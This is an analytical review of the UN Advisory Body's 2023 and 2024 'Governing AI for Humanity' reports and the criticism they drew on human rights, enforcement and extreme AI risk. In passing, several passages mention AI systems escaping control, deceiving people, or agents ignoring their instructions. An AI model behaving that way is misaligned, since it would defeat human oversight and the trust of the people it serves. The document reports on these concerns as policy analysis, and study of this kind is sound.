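# Reception and criticism of the UN AI Advisory Body's "Governing AI for Humanity"

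## What the Advisory Body was and what its two reports proposed

*Governing AI for Humanity* is the shared title of two reports on how governments might manage artificial intelligence together. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts, wrote them for UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The interim report came out in December 2023 and the final report in September 2024. The Advisory Body could only advise, so its proposals depended on the UN's 193 member states. During the same months, those states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology.

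A draft of the final report also leaked in July 2024, so critics had three texts to respond to within nine months. The interim report describes tasks that some institution ought to carry out, while the draft and the final report propose particular new institutions.

### Members and mandate

The idea of an AI advisory body goes back to Guterres's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, but he did not set one up until 26 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. In his launch remarks, recorded by the UN in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he asked the body for preliminary recommendations by the end of that year. They were to cover the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and its use for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 development targets that UN members set for 2030. He added that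 the body's work would feed into the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact.

The UN chose the members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and they came from 33 countries. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists five who worked for technology companies at the time: James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google-Alphabet; Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft; Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI; Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony; and Nazneen Rajani, a lead researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Manyika co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI.

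Several members held government office, including the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and Singapore's chief AI officer. Many members were university researchers, two of them from China and one from Russia. Nighat Dad ran the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, was also a member, and his office housed the group's small secretariat. Donors paid for it outside the regular UN budget.

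All members served in a personal capacity, so signing did not commit Crampton's employer, Microsoft, or any minister's government. Both reports carry a note describing the content as a "majority consensus", under which "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Neither report lists dissents, so it is hard to know how contested any one proposal was inside the group.

The terms of reference, which both reports reproduce, set competing aims. The Advisory Body was to produce a first report with a high-level analysis of options, and a second, by 31 August 2024, that might give detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". But its members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

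### The interim report: five principles and seven functions

The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) announced the interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the group first met. The report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), starts from what the members called a global governance deficit. They argued that governments, companies and international bodies had already written many principles for AI but had not aligned on how to apply them, and that many countries, especially in the Global South, had been largely absent from the discussion.

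Five guiding principles follow. Governance of AI should be:

1. inclusive, by and for the benefit of all;
2. in the public interest;
3. in step with the governance of data and the promotion of data commons, meaning pools of data open to public use;
4. universal, networked and rooted in multi-stakeholder collaboration, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments;
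5. anchored in the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the SDGs.

The text under the second principle is firmer than its heading. The members wrote that self-regulation by companies would not be enough and that "binding norms enforced by member states consistently are needed". Binding norms are rules that states or companies are legally required to follow. That sentence calls for enforcement by national governments, not by an international body.

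The seven functions are the minimum that an international system for AI should perform. The Advisory Body ranked them by "institutional hardness", roughly the amount of authority each would require. It also broke them down into 15 narrower tasks and estimated how long each would take to establish. The table combines this ranking and breakdown.

| Function | What it would involve | Estimated time to set up |
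|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess AI's future directions and implications | Independent expert assessments, perhaps every six months, on the model of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make different countries' rules compatible and ground them in international norms | A Global AI Governance Framework with the endorsement of UN members | 6–24 months |
| 3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks | Common technical and social standards, and links between national AI safety institutes | 12–24 months |
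| 4. Facilitate the development and use of AI for economic and social benefit | Arrangements for data labelling, cross-border testing, legal liability and dispute resolution | 12–24 months |
| 5. Promote collaboration on talent, computing power, data and open models | Shared resources for researchers and entrepreneurs, with the physics laboratory CERN as one model | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response | A global capacity to detect and respond to threats to international stability | More than 36 months |
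| 7. Compliance and accountability based on norms | Negotiation of binding or non-binding rules, and reporting and verification of compliance | 24 to more than 36 months |

The wording of the seventh function matters for the later argument over accountability. Its title refers to "norms" without calling them binding. In the text below it, the members said only that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and that non-binding norms could also play an important role. They added that the UN should not try to be the sole arbiter of AI governance. The United Nations press release summarized this as "developing binding accountability norms", which is a firmer commitment than the report contains.

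The UN AI Advisory Body deliberately left the question of who should do these jobs to the next phase. It described its approach as "form follows function" and proposed no single institutional model.

### The consultation

Anyone could comment on the interim report through an online form until 31 March 2024. Meetings and expert sessions took place during and after the comment period. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) reports that more than 2,000 people took part in total. There were 18 "deep dives" (expert discussions of single subjects), over 50 other engagements around the world, and more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals.

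The deep dives took place between late March and late May 2024 and drew more than 500 experts. Their subjects included agriculture, children, intellectual property, open-source AI and the views of religious communities. Three sessions covered peace and security. The group also commissioned two surveys. In May, 348 experts from 68 countries rated their concern about different harms from AI. In August, over 120 experts from 38 countries estimated how soon its benefits would arrive.

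These are large numbers for a process of a few months, though they measure attendance, not influence. The geographical spread was also uneven. An annex to the final report lists 47 meetings and events, of which 15 are labelled "Europe", ten "Global", three "Latin America" and two "Africa". Half of the respondents to the May survey were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. The organisers had built the invitation list from their own networks and kept adding people from less represented regions while the survey was open.

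### From the leaked draft to the final report

The leaked draft was labelled "DRAFT Final Report, July 7, 2024", according to *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. It already proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity network, a fund, a data framework and an AI office. Kerry's (2024) commentary for the Brookings Institution, *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, was still based on the leaked text on 29 August. The final report came out on 19 September, nearly three weeks after the deadline in the terms of reference.

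In that document, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members restated the five principles and sorted the governance deficit into three gaps. The first was representation, since 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI agreements outside the UN. The others were coordination, between those agreements and within the UN itself, and implementation, the step from commitments to results. Seven recommendations respond to these gaps:

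1. An international scientific panel on AI would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with extra reports when new risks emerge.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance would bring governments and other stakeholders together twice a year, on the margins of existing UN meetings, to compare approaches and share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily.
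3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, debate their quality and identify what is missing.
4. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres that train officials and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI would collect money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources to help countries that cannot otherwise obtain computing power, data and models.
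6. A global AI data framework would set out shared definitions, principles and standards for the data used to train AI, including where it comes from.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would report to the Secretary-General, support the other six proposals and coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

Most of these proposals are modest in their details. The scientific panel would have 30 to 50 members, appointed through a mix of government nomination and self-nomination, and would not necessarily do its own research. The standards exchange would not write standards; the main international bodies had already adopted 117 by mid-2024. The data framework would create no new data rights, and its results "need not be binding law". The fund, however, would need substantial money. The UN AI Advisory Body cited indicative estimates of $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions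 from companies, and pointed out that this was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023.

The recommendations mostly address the softer functions in the interim report. The panel corresponds to the first function, the dialogue to the second and the standards exchange to the third. The network, the fund and the data framework cover much of the fourth and fifth. The sixth and seventh have no institution of their own and are addressed only through voluntary incident sharing at the dialogue and the panel's reports on emerging risks. None of the seven recommendations would give a UN body the power to inspect an AI developer, verify compliance or impose a penalty.

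The members wrote that, according to feedback from the consultation, functions such as monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and the case for them had not yet been made. They also found little interest among member states in an expensive new organisation, so they discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being.

The members gave their clearest support for new binding law in a passage on security, outside the numbered list. They urged states to act on a call from Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross to complete negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026.

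### The Global Digital Compact

Heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024 at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York, three days after the final report appeared. So for nearly all of the negotiation, the only versions of the report circulating publicly were the interim report and, from July, the leaked draft.

The compact nonetheless overlaps heavily with the report. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* slides, which its secretariat prepared for briefings after the summit, compare the two. In paragraph 56, member states committed to establishing an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and beginning a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which correspond to the first two recommendations. They left the terms of reference of both for later negotiation. They were more cautious about money. In paragraph 63, they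 asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity that take the proposed fund into account, but they did not create the fund. In paragraph 72, they requested a proposal for an office to coordinate digital work across the UN system, building on the existing office of the Envoy on Technology.

The standards exchange and the data framework did not become institutions. Instead, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* calls on existing standards organisations to collaborate and encourages countries to cooperate in building representative data sets. The compact also applies only to "the non-military domain", so it does not cover the Advisory Body's appeal on autonomous weapons.

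## Civil society on inclusion, human rights and enforcement

Most of the detailed criticism from civil society came during the consultation and so addresses the interim report. The respondents wanted global governance of AI, accepted that the UN had a part in it, and agreed with much of the Advisory Body's account of the problems. Their main complaint was that the proposed remedies did not match the problems it had identified.

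### Agreement about concentrated power

Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, described the interim report's attention to people outside the centres of AI development as "noteworthy and vital". Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that Western and Chinese rules may protect the places that write them but do little for anyone else. He warned that people elsewhere may miss out on the benefits of AI and bear more of the labour and resource burden.

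Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, took a similar view in *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance*. It endorsed the statement that the benefits of AI were "accruing largely to a handful of states, companies, and individuals". In its May 2024 feedback, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, praised the balance between positive and negative impacts and the members' insistence that AI governance leave no gaps in accountability.

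Nordås (2024), a trade economist, thought it premature to state as fact that only a handful were benefiting from AI. Perhaps only very large companies or rich governments can pay for the initial innovations, but the gains spread once AI is part of everyday software, and early research found that the least experienced workers gained most from using it. This objection concerns who benefits from AI and hardly addresses the claim about who controls it.

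In the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body was more careful on the same point, writing that widening digital divides "could" limit the benefits to a few. It still stated as fact that AI development concentrates power and wealth. It added that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters, but conceded that this is only a proxy because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

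### What the critics found missing

Research ICT Africa wanted the Advisory Body to examine the causes of inequality and exploitation more closely, and to recognise a need for redress and redistribution. The global fund proposed in the final report would redistribute some resources, but it would not compensate people harmed by AI.

APC asked for concrete ways to take part. It wanted "built-in mechanisms for participation" to back up the interim report's call for inclusion. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights organisation, was more specific. It proposed:

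- strengthening the consultative status through which non-governmental organisations gain access to UN meetings;
- hybrid meetings in which remote participants have equal standing;
- recognition of the procedures that civil society already uses to nominate its own representatives, particularly at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy.

Kaye went further and argued that civil society groups and technical experts should be accredited participants who could chair the resulting bodies.

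The members partly met these requests. Their final report proposed including civil society in the standards exchange, on the fund's board and in one portion of each policy dialogue session. But civil society would share that portion with technology companies, and the members did not specify how to choose the participants.

APC's other main request was a gender perspective throughout. It wanted the Advisory Body to examine how automated systems affect women, girls and people of diverse genders differently. Its examples included surveillance of women who defend human rights, and the sexist abuse that spreads when platforms underinvest in content moderation. APC also wanted women to help build and govern AI, and governments to commit to digital policies that serve gender equality. The Advisory Body held an expert session on gender in May 2024. The final report discusses the shortage of women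 in technical and leadership jobs, but none of its seven recommendations mentions gender.

Derechos Digitales focused on the economics of AI production, arguing that some countries receive the applications while others are left with electronic waste, predatory mining and insecure work such as data labelling. It wanted international commitments to apply labour and environmental law along the whole production chain, and asked the Advisory Body to consider taxation and competition measures. It also called for human rights impact assessments, which review how an AI system might affect people's rights, at each stage of the system's life. These assessments would be open to the public and to the people affected.

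The final report addresses little of this. A box on economic opportunities mentions decent conditions for data annotators, and a footnote cites the global minimum tax deal as evidence that states can cooperate on difficult economic questions. The recommendations contain no measures on tax or labour and no call for human rights impact assessments.

### Kaye's question about compatible rules

Kaye compared the interim report's proposals with the problem it described. The members had written that a small number of companies and states controlled AI, while its harms fell unevenly on everyone else. One would expect the remedy to spread that control or protect the people harmed. Kaye credited the members with proposing investment in computing power, data and skills. But they also put a great deal of weight on interoperability, the aim of the second function, and on harmonised standards, the aim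 of the third.

In engineering, interoperability means that different systems can work together. Kaye could not find an explanation of what it meant for laws, or of why it would help. He asked why a country with its own approach to data protection should make its rules compatible with those of a country that had chosen differently. Multinational companies would gain predictability, but he was unsure who else would benefit. He thought that varied rules across about 190 jurisdictions might be a reasonable response to concentrated power, even if they made things harder for industry.

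He accepted that harmonisation might serve human rights or development, and asked the members to explain how. He also found it "puzzling" that they had not considered competition law, which exists to deal with concentrated economic power.

Derechos Digitales asked the Advisory Body to remove legal interoperability from the text until its implications were clear. It wanted states to remain free to restrict particular AI products, tax companies and apply antitrust law. Nordås also had doubts about interoperability, writing that it seems to be the solution whenever countries cannot agree on standards but is "easier said than done". She also asked whether existing antitrust rules were adequate for markets that AI had changed.

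The UN AI Advisory Body gave a fuller justification in the final report. It argued that without common rules, governments may compete for business by weakening their own rules, in a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights. It also reported that businesses, including small firms in developing countries, had complained about the cost of inconsistent standards. This answers Kaye's question about who besides multinationals would benefit.

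It does not settle the dispute with Derechos Digitales, which feared a race to the bottom for the opposite reason, that governments that must agree on common rules may settle for weak ones. A common minimum that countries could exceed would address both fears, but the report does not recommend one. The report comes closest to a concession when it promises that its proposed data framework would not override national data protection law.

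The final version of "Governing AI for Humanity" lists competition law as a possible topic for workshops connected to the policy dialogue, and notes elsewhere that it remains a matter for national and regional authorities. Their responsibility for it is a weak reason to leave it out of the recommendations, because data protection is also largely a matter for those authorities and the report still proposes a global framework for training data.

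### The missing human rights office

Kaye welcomed the fifth guiding principle, which anchors AI governance in the UN Charter and human rights law, and thought it could have come first. But he was surprised that the interim report never mentioned the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which had already done significant work on AI. He called the omission "glaring" and asked for OHCHR to have a central role. He also noted that the report left out the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out the duties of states and the responsibilities of companies when business activity harms people's rights.

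The final report corrects both omissions, though only modestly. Under its proposals, OHCHR could lend staff to the AI office, contribute to the policy dialogue on human rights accountability, and take part in work on standards. None of these roles would give it new authority or money, though Kaye had pointed out that it was among the UN's most poorly resourced institutions. The report cites the Guiding Principles as relevant experience in dealing with companies but does not base a mechanism on them.

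The Advisory Body did write that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance and that this applied to every recommendation. According to its summary of the consultation, the fifth principle received the strongest support from all groups of respondents, including the private sector.

### What became of the enforcement functions

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, made the harshest comment on the interim report's institutional proposals. In *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), it called the seven proposed functions "shockingly under-ambitious". It argued that six of them covered only observation, self-regulation and soft law (non-binding guidance), and that the seventh, on compliance and accountability, was underdeveloped. AlgorithmWatch also objected to the report's language about existential threats.

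This count is a little harsh, because the sixth function included coordinating emergency responses and the fourth included arrangements for legal liability. But AlgorithmWatch was right that most of the functions involved no enforcement, and even the seventh left open whether its norms would be binding.

The final report moved further in the direction AlgorithmWatch disliked, making most of the sixth and seventh functions possible tasks for a future agency. The table tracks the main tasks in those two functions.

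| Task in the interim report | What the final report recommends or suggests | What a future agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor risks (function 6) | Annual reports by the scientific panel, and extra reports on new risks | Monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave human rights breaches |
| Report incidents (function 6) | Voluntary sharing of significant incidents that strained or overwhelmed state agencies | Receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse |
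| Coordinate emergency response (function 6) | No mechanism, though dialogue might build contacts for use in a crisis | Coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm |
| Develop norms (function 7) | Discussion of governance practices, and a register of existing standards | Develop and issue norms and standards for AI safety |
| Verify compliance (function 7) | Peer pressure, and information about self-assessment tools | Verify compliance with international obligations |

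The recommendation on incident reporting shows how much the proposals had softened. Each state would decide whether to disclose an incident, and the recommendation covers only incidents that "stretched or exceeded" what the state's agencies could handle. A discriminatory welfare algorithm could harm thousands of people without meeting that threshold.

The members also acknowledged in the final report that accountability and remedies for harm were often absent from the existing system and that "compliance rests on voluntarism". The measures they recommended are also voluntary. They do mention binding rules in the discussion around the recommendations. In a box on open and closed AI systems, they call for "binding norms" for developers, and in a footnote they suggest that the policy dialogue could debate stricter measures, such as a ban on uncontrollable AI systems or a requirement that the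 consequences of any system be traceable to someone legally responsible.

### "An international AI agency?"

The members explained their caution in a section of the final report titled "An international AI agency?". They wrote that states might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers "if the risks of AI become more serious, and more concentrated".

The Advisory Body's members did not recommend an entity with enforcement powers, partly for political reasons. The consultation had shown too little support for one, and they wanted proposals that were realistic within a year. Opinion in the consultation was divided, however. In their summary of the feedback, the members noted that some organisations had asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth", but they did not say how many took either side.

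The other reasons concern the technology. The usual model for an AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power peacefully in return for guarantees that they will not build weapons. That bargain depends on specific materials that states largely control, and on weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide. The members thought AI had none of these features, because its applications are very broad, companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities, and turning it into a weapon may be cheap and easy to conceal.

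The Advisory Body's members found more promise in arrangements that work without a treaty. They described the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, as a useful template. Its member countries review one another's performance, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations suffer damage to their reputation. This approach falls between voluntary discussion and an inspectorate. But the Advisory Body did not include peer review among the purposes of its policy dialogue, so its recommendations omitted even this milder form of enforcement.

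In the same section, the members gave an argument against their own conclusion, warning that a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late because AI systems are fast and opaque. They proposed that the scientific panel commission research on when an agency would become necessary. Possible triggers included the prospect of uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". Most of the harms that civil society groups had raised, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitative labour, would not count as any of these triggers, however widespread they became.

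These reasons are a fairly strong reply to supporters of a global inspectorate, because an agency cannot verify obligations that states have not accepted. They are a weaker reply to the critics in the consultation, several of whom had asked for something else. AlgorithmWatch had called it "perfectly understandable" that the UN did not think a binding global treaty feasible. It wanted the Advisory Body to analyse existing hard law, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Japan's law on digital platforms, and to advise other countries on how to adopt similar rules.

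The guidance that AlgorithmWatch requested required neither a treaty nor an agency, but the final report does not offer it. The report lists 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and suggests that the AI office could compile examples of legislation from around the world. The recommendations could also have included a central role for OHCHR, as Kaye wanted, and the impact assessments that Derechos Digitales wanted, even without an enforcement agency.

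### New institutions or stronger rules

APC agreed that the UN would be a suitable place for a body dedicated to AI, but worried about bureaucracy and cost. It argued that existing UN bodies often fell short because they lacked money and political backing, and that adding another would spread resources more thinly and create legal uncertainty. It preferred to improve coordination and give new tasks to existing bodies where possible. AlgorithmWatch wanted a clear focus on binding rules.

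The two positions are compatible, since one is about institutions and the other about law. AlgorithmWatch expected governments, primarily, to enforce the rules and did not ask for a large UN organisation. APC also wanted accountability with real consequences, including a halt to technological development that exceeded a set level of risk. It did not explain which existing body could order such a halt, which is the weak point in its case against new institutions. The final report's small AI office, with staff borrowed from other agencies, reflects APC's caution about bureaucracy but does not provide the accountability that both groups wanted.

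Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, had supported the members' work throughout the process. *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), which it published eleven days after the Advisory Body's own report, describes the result as more of a "plug-in" proposal than the ambitious intervention that the interim report had promised. The organisation argued that the members had abandoned "form follows function", since they started by asking which functions the world needed and ended by filling gaps between existing initiatives. It feared that these additions, including the small office, would prove irrelevant in an already crowded field.

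The text mostly supports this reading. The members repeated in the final report that functions should guide the choice of institutions, but organised their recommendations around gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

Global Partners Digital also objected that the final report gave less attention to common norms, which it regarded as the core of the UN's mission. The clearest evidence is that the report dropped the Global AI Governance Framework, which had been part of the second function. The policy dialogue that replaced it would promote "common understandings" but give UN members nothing to endorse. Global Partners Digital also disagreed with the order of work and thought the UN should build its capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before it helped countries gain access to AI.

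Finally, Global Partners Digital expected the AI office to be in New York and to run most of the new processes, which it feared could make them more closed and opaque. Many UN agencies and forums work on digital policy, and this gives non-governmental groups several ways to influence it. The final report does spread out some of the work, with meetings in Geneva and the Global South and a steering committee that other UN agencies would help lead. But the office would support all the other proposals, so groups without access to it would have fewer alternatives.

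Governments were to consult other stakeholders when they negotiated the terms of the scientific panel and the dialogue. Global Partners Digital urged human rights groups and the communities most affected by AI to take part in those talks, which were due to begin during the General Assembly session that ran until September 2025.

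## The dispute over extreme risks from advanced AI

Most civil society groups in the consultation wrote about harms that AI was already causing. Some researchers were more worried about extreme risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction or the loss of human control. They thought the Advisory Body had barely mentioned these risks, while other critics thought it had said too much about them.

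### The wording of the interim report

Both sides were reacting to very little text. Paragraph 29 of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023) concerns "larger safety issues", and most of it is about weapons and policing. The members wrote that machines should never target and harm people autonomously, and noted that many jurisdictions consider real-time biometric surveillance by police an unacceptable risk. Only the last sentence deals with extreme risks. There the members reported "concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", including the possibility of "an existential threat to humanity", and added in brackets that there were "debates over whether and how to assess such threats".

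The advisory body's members took no position on whether the threat from advanced AI was real. They were a little firmer under the sixth function, on monitoring and emergencies, where they wrote that "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out. The tasks they listed for that function include "off-switches", which they expected to take more than three years to set up.

### The case that this was too little

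The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* has 17 signatories from New York University and the University of Oxford, where the institute was based, including the philosophers Toby Ord and Jeff Sebo. The signatories said the view that AI could cause extinction or civilisational collapse was mainstream among leading AI labs, international leaders and relevant experts. They argued that paragraph 29 of the interim report might leave readers doubting whether to take this threat seriously, because it mentions the threat only as something people are concerned about, and adds a reservation. They proposed replacement text that placed AI beside pandemics, climate catastrophe and nuclear war.

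This is a fair reading of paragraph 29. The signatories' criticism that the sixth function "conspicuously" omitted explicit reference to existential risk is less fair. The term is missing, but the sentence on rogue AI is clearly about the same danger.

They also wanted the precautionary principle to become a guiding principle, and borrowed the wording from the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. The Advisory Body had already used the idea in paragraph 31, but only as a general remark about AI risks. The signatories' practical requests were:

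- crisis exercises, in which states would act out scenarios such as an AI system copying itself to other data centres;
- conditional commitments, in which states would agree in advance how to respond if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or computing power, for example with a coordinated pause in development;
- more caution about open models, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back.

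The conditional commitments are the most useful of these ideas, because a government that doubts the risk could still accept an obligation that applies only if AI capabilities cross a threshold. But they would work only if somebody could measure those capabilities reliably.

The submission also discusses the possibility that future AI systems could be conscious or have interests of their own. The signatories asked for governance to benefit everyone with moral standing, including animals, future people and perhaps some AI systems. They warned that people might otherwise mistreat such systems on a large scale without knowing it.

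Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests whether AI systems can deceive people or evade human control, focused its submission on measurement. It proposed a UN AI Observatory that would advance the science of evaluations, which are systematic measurements of what AI systems can do and tend to do. The observatory would also give national AI safety institutes a protected channel for sharing results, and would track harms, near misses and other incidents across borders.

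Apollo argued that an evaluation may measure the wrong property or give a different result when repeated. A system's risks can also change after release, for instance when its developer gives it internet access, so it may need retesting. Apollo thought it unlikely that every country would have robust testing within five years, and wanted the observatory to pass on findings from the few that did. As an evaluator, Apollo had an interest in a larger role for evaluations, but its proposal would also be useful to governments that care little about extinction, since they too need to know whether safety tests work.

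### The case that it was too much

AlgorithmWatch objected to what it called the interim report's "existential threat" rhetoric. It traced this language to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, and to funding from technology firms and investors. It argued that such language distracts from existing problems, and that longtermists could excuse harm to people today for a greater good later. It wanted major work on "yet unknowable harms" to wait until governments had tackled the current ones. Kaye, who praised the attention to people outside the centres of AI development, showed a similar concern with who is being harmed now.

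The argument about excusing present harm does not fit the Global Priorities Institute submission. Its signatories wrote about a threat "in the coming decades", which would affect many people alive today, and they also wanted precaution to cover large-scale harm to vulnerable populations. AlgorithmWatch's proposal to deal with discrimination and surveillance before future risks could mean never dealing with future risks, because those present harms are unlikely ever to be solved completely.

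Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, objected for another reason. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, she argued that AI is a set of software techniques and services, so it makes no sense to ask what "AI" will do. She suggested rewriting the sentence on rogue AI to say that a system might temporarily escape control, as arguably happens in airline pricing errors and "flash crashes" on financial markets. She also asked the members not to call governance bodies "observatories", because the word implied that technology was as far beyond human control as the stars. Apollo had chosen that name by analogy with the institutions that measure astronomical and geophysical events.

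Bryson urged the members to embrace binding rules, which she considered much less disputed than the existential threat. She thought it normal for governments to address known harms and for regulation to lag behind technology.

This is the main disagreement with the Global Priorities Institute. Waiting for known harms works well when the first cases are small enough to learn from, but after an extinction nobody would be left to learn. Under a precautionary approach, however, a sufficiently terrible scenario can seem to justify almost any restriction. The Rio wording limits this by requiring measures to be cost-effective. Crisis exercises would probably meet that requirement, but an international pause in AI development would be much harder to justify.

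### Whether attention to one risk crowds out the other

The interim report gives little support to the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It contains only a few sentences on extreme risks, and its two-page list of risks includes discrimination, biometric recognition, deepfakes and concentrated power but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

Many of the remedies also overlap. AlgorithmWatch wanted thorough assessment of emotion recognition systems because it doubted that they worked, and Apollo wanted research into whether evaluations measure what they are supposed to. An incident database could record both discriminatory decisions and cases where AI agents ignored their instructions.

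There is a real conflict over open models, however. The UN AI Advisory Body presented shared models and data as a way to spread the benefits of AI, especially to entrepreneurs in regions with little AI capacity. The Global Priorities Institute signatories wanted the promotion of open-source models removed from the fifth function. They suggested giving people access to safe services without publishing the models' weights, but this would leave users dependent on the developer.

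The best evidence for AlgorithmWatch's fear came after its submission, in the final report. Most of the triggers the members suggested there for creating an international AI agency were extreme risks, not present harms.

### What changed in the final report

The UN AI Advisory Body did not expand the discussion of existential risk in the final report's section on risks, where the word "existential" does not appear. It also did not add precaution to its five principles. The signatories had also asked for expert sessions on existential risk and on the moral standing of AI systems, but neither topic is on the list of "deep dives".

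Apollo was somewhat more successful. The members wrote that the UN could offer researchers a "safe harbour" to exchange ideas on the "state of the art", which closely resembles Apollo's description of its observatory. But the scientific panel they recommended would have no mandate to coordinate the testing of AI systems, and incident sharing would be voluntary.

The members organised risks by vulnerability, asking who might be harmed and who should be accountable. This works well for discrimination or surveillance, where particular groups suffer most, but is less helpful for extinction, to which everyone is vulnerable.

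They supported their account with the May 2024 survey of 348 experts, which they called the Risk Global Pulse Check. Respondents rated how concerned they were, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned about harms from AI. The table shows the six kinds of harm that worried the most respondents and the two that worried the fewest. "Western group" is short for the UN's Western European and Others Group.

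| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use in armed conflict by states | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
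| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Unintended autonomous actions, which included loss of human control and deceptive behaviour by AI agents, ranked near the bottom. This gives limited support to the members' decision to say little about extreme risks, because the question covered only the period to November 2025, while the Global Priorities Institute signatories were writing about decades, and no item covered extinction. The results also do not represent AI experts in general because of how the organisers chose whom to invite.

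On average, respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about autonomous actions than those within it, and the gap was among the largest in the survey. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that loss of control mainly worries rich countries.

The same respondents were also more concerned about discrimination and human rights violations, and women were more concerned than men about all 14 kinds of harm. This suggests that worry about one kind of risk does not displace worry about another, but the evidence is limited because some groups may give higher ratings overall, and a survey of concern does not measure how governments divide their money and time.

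### Assaad's objection to the final report

Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, made a different complaint about the final report in an article that Asia Times republished from The Conversation. Assaad thought the report was a small step forward but objected to the members' statement that nobody "understands all of AI's inner workings enough to fully control its outputs" or to foresee how AI will evolve.

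Assaad called this factually incorrect, arguing that some systems are "black boxes" but that engineers generally understand AI systems well, and that not all of them are equally complex. Assaad also criticised the suggestion that AI evolves of its own accord, saying it shifts responsibility away from the people who build these systems and gives the industry a "creative scapegoat". Separately, Assaad described the word "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements by AI models, as marketing.

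The objection does not really refute the members' claim that nobody understands *all* of AI's workings well enough for *full* control, which can be true even if engineers understand most systems well. Assaad's example of a different kind of system, facial recognition based on deep learning, is also poor, because deep learning systems are often black boxes too. Still, the claim does treat AI as a single thing. The members' more careful wording elsewhere, "many AI models remain opaque", would have avoided this problem.

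The scapegoat charge is even weaker. In the next sentence, the members complained that decision makers are not held accountable for building or using systems they do not understand, so they were treating the opacity of AI as a reason for more accountability.

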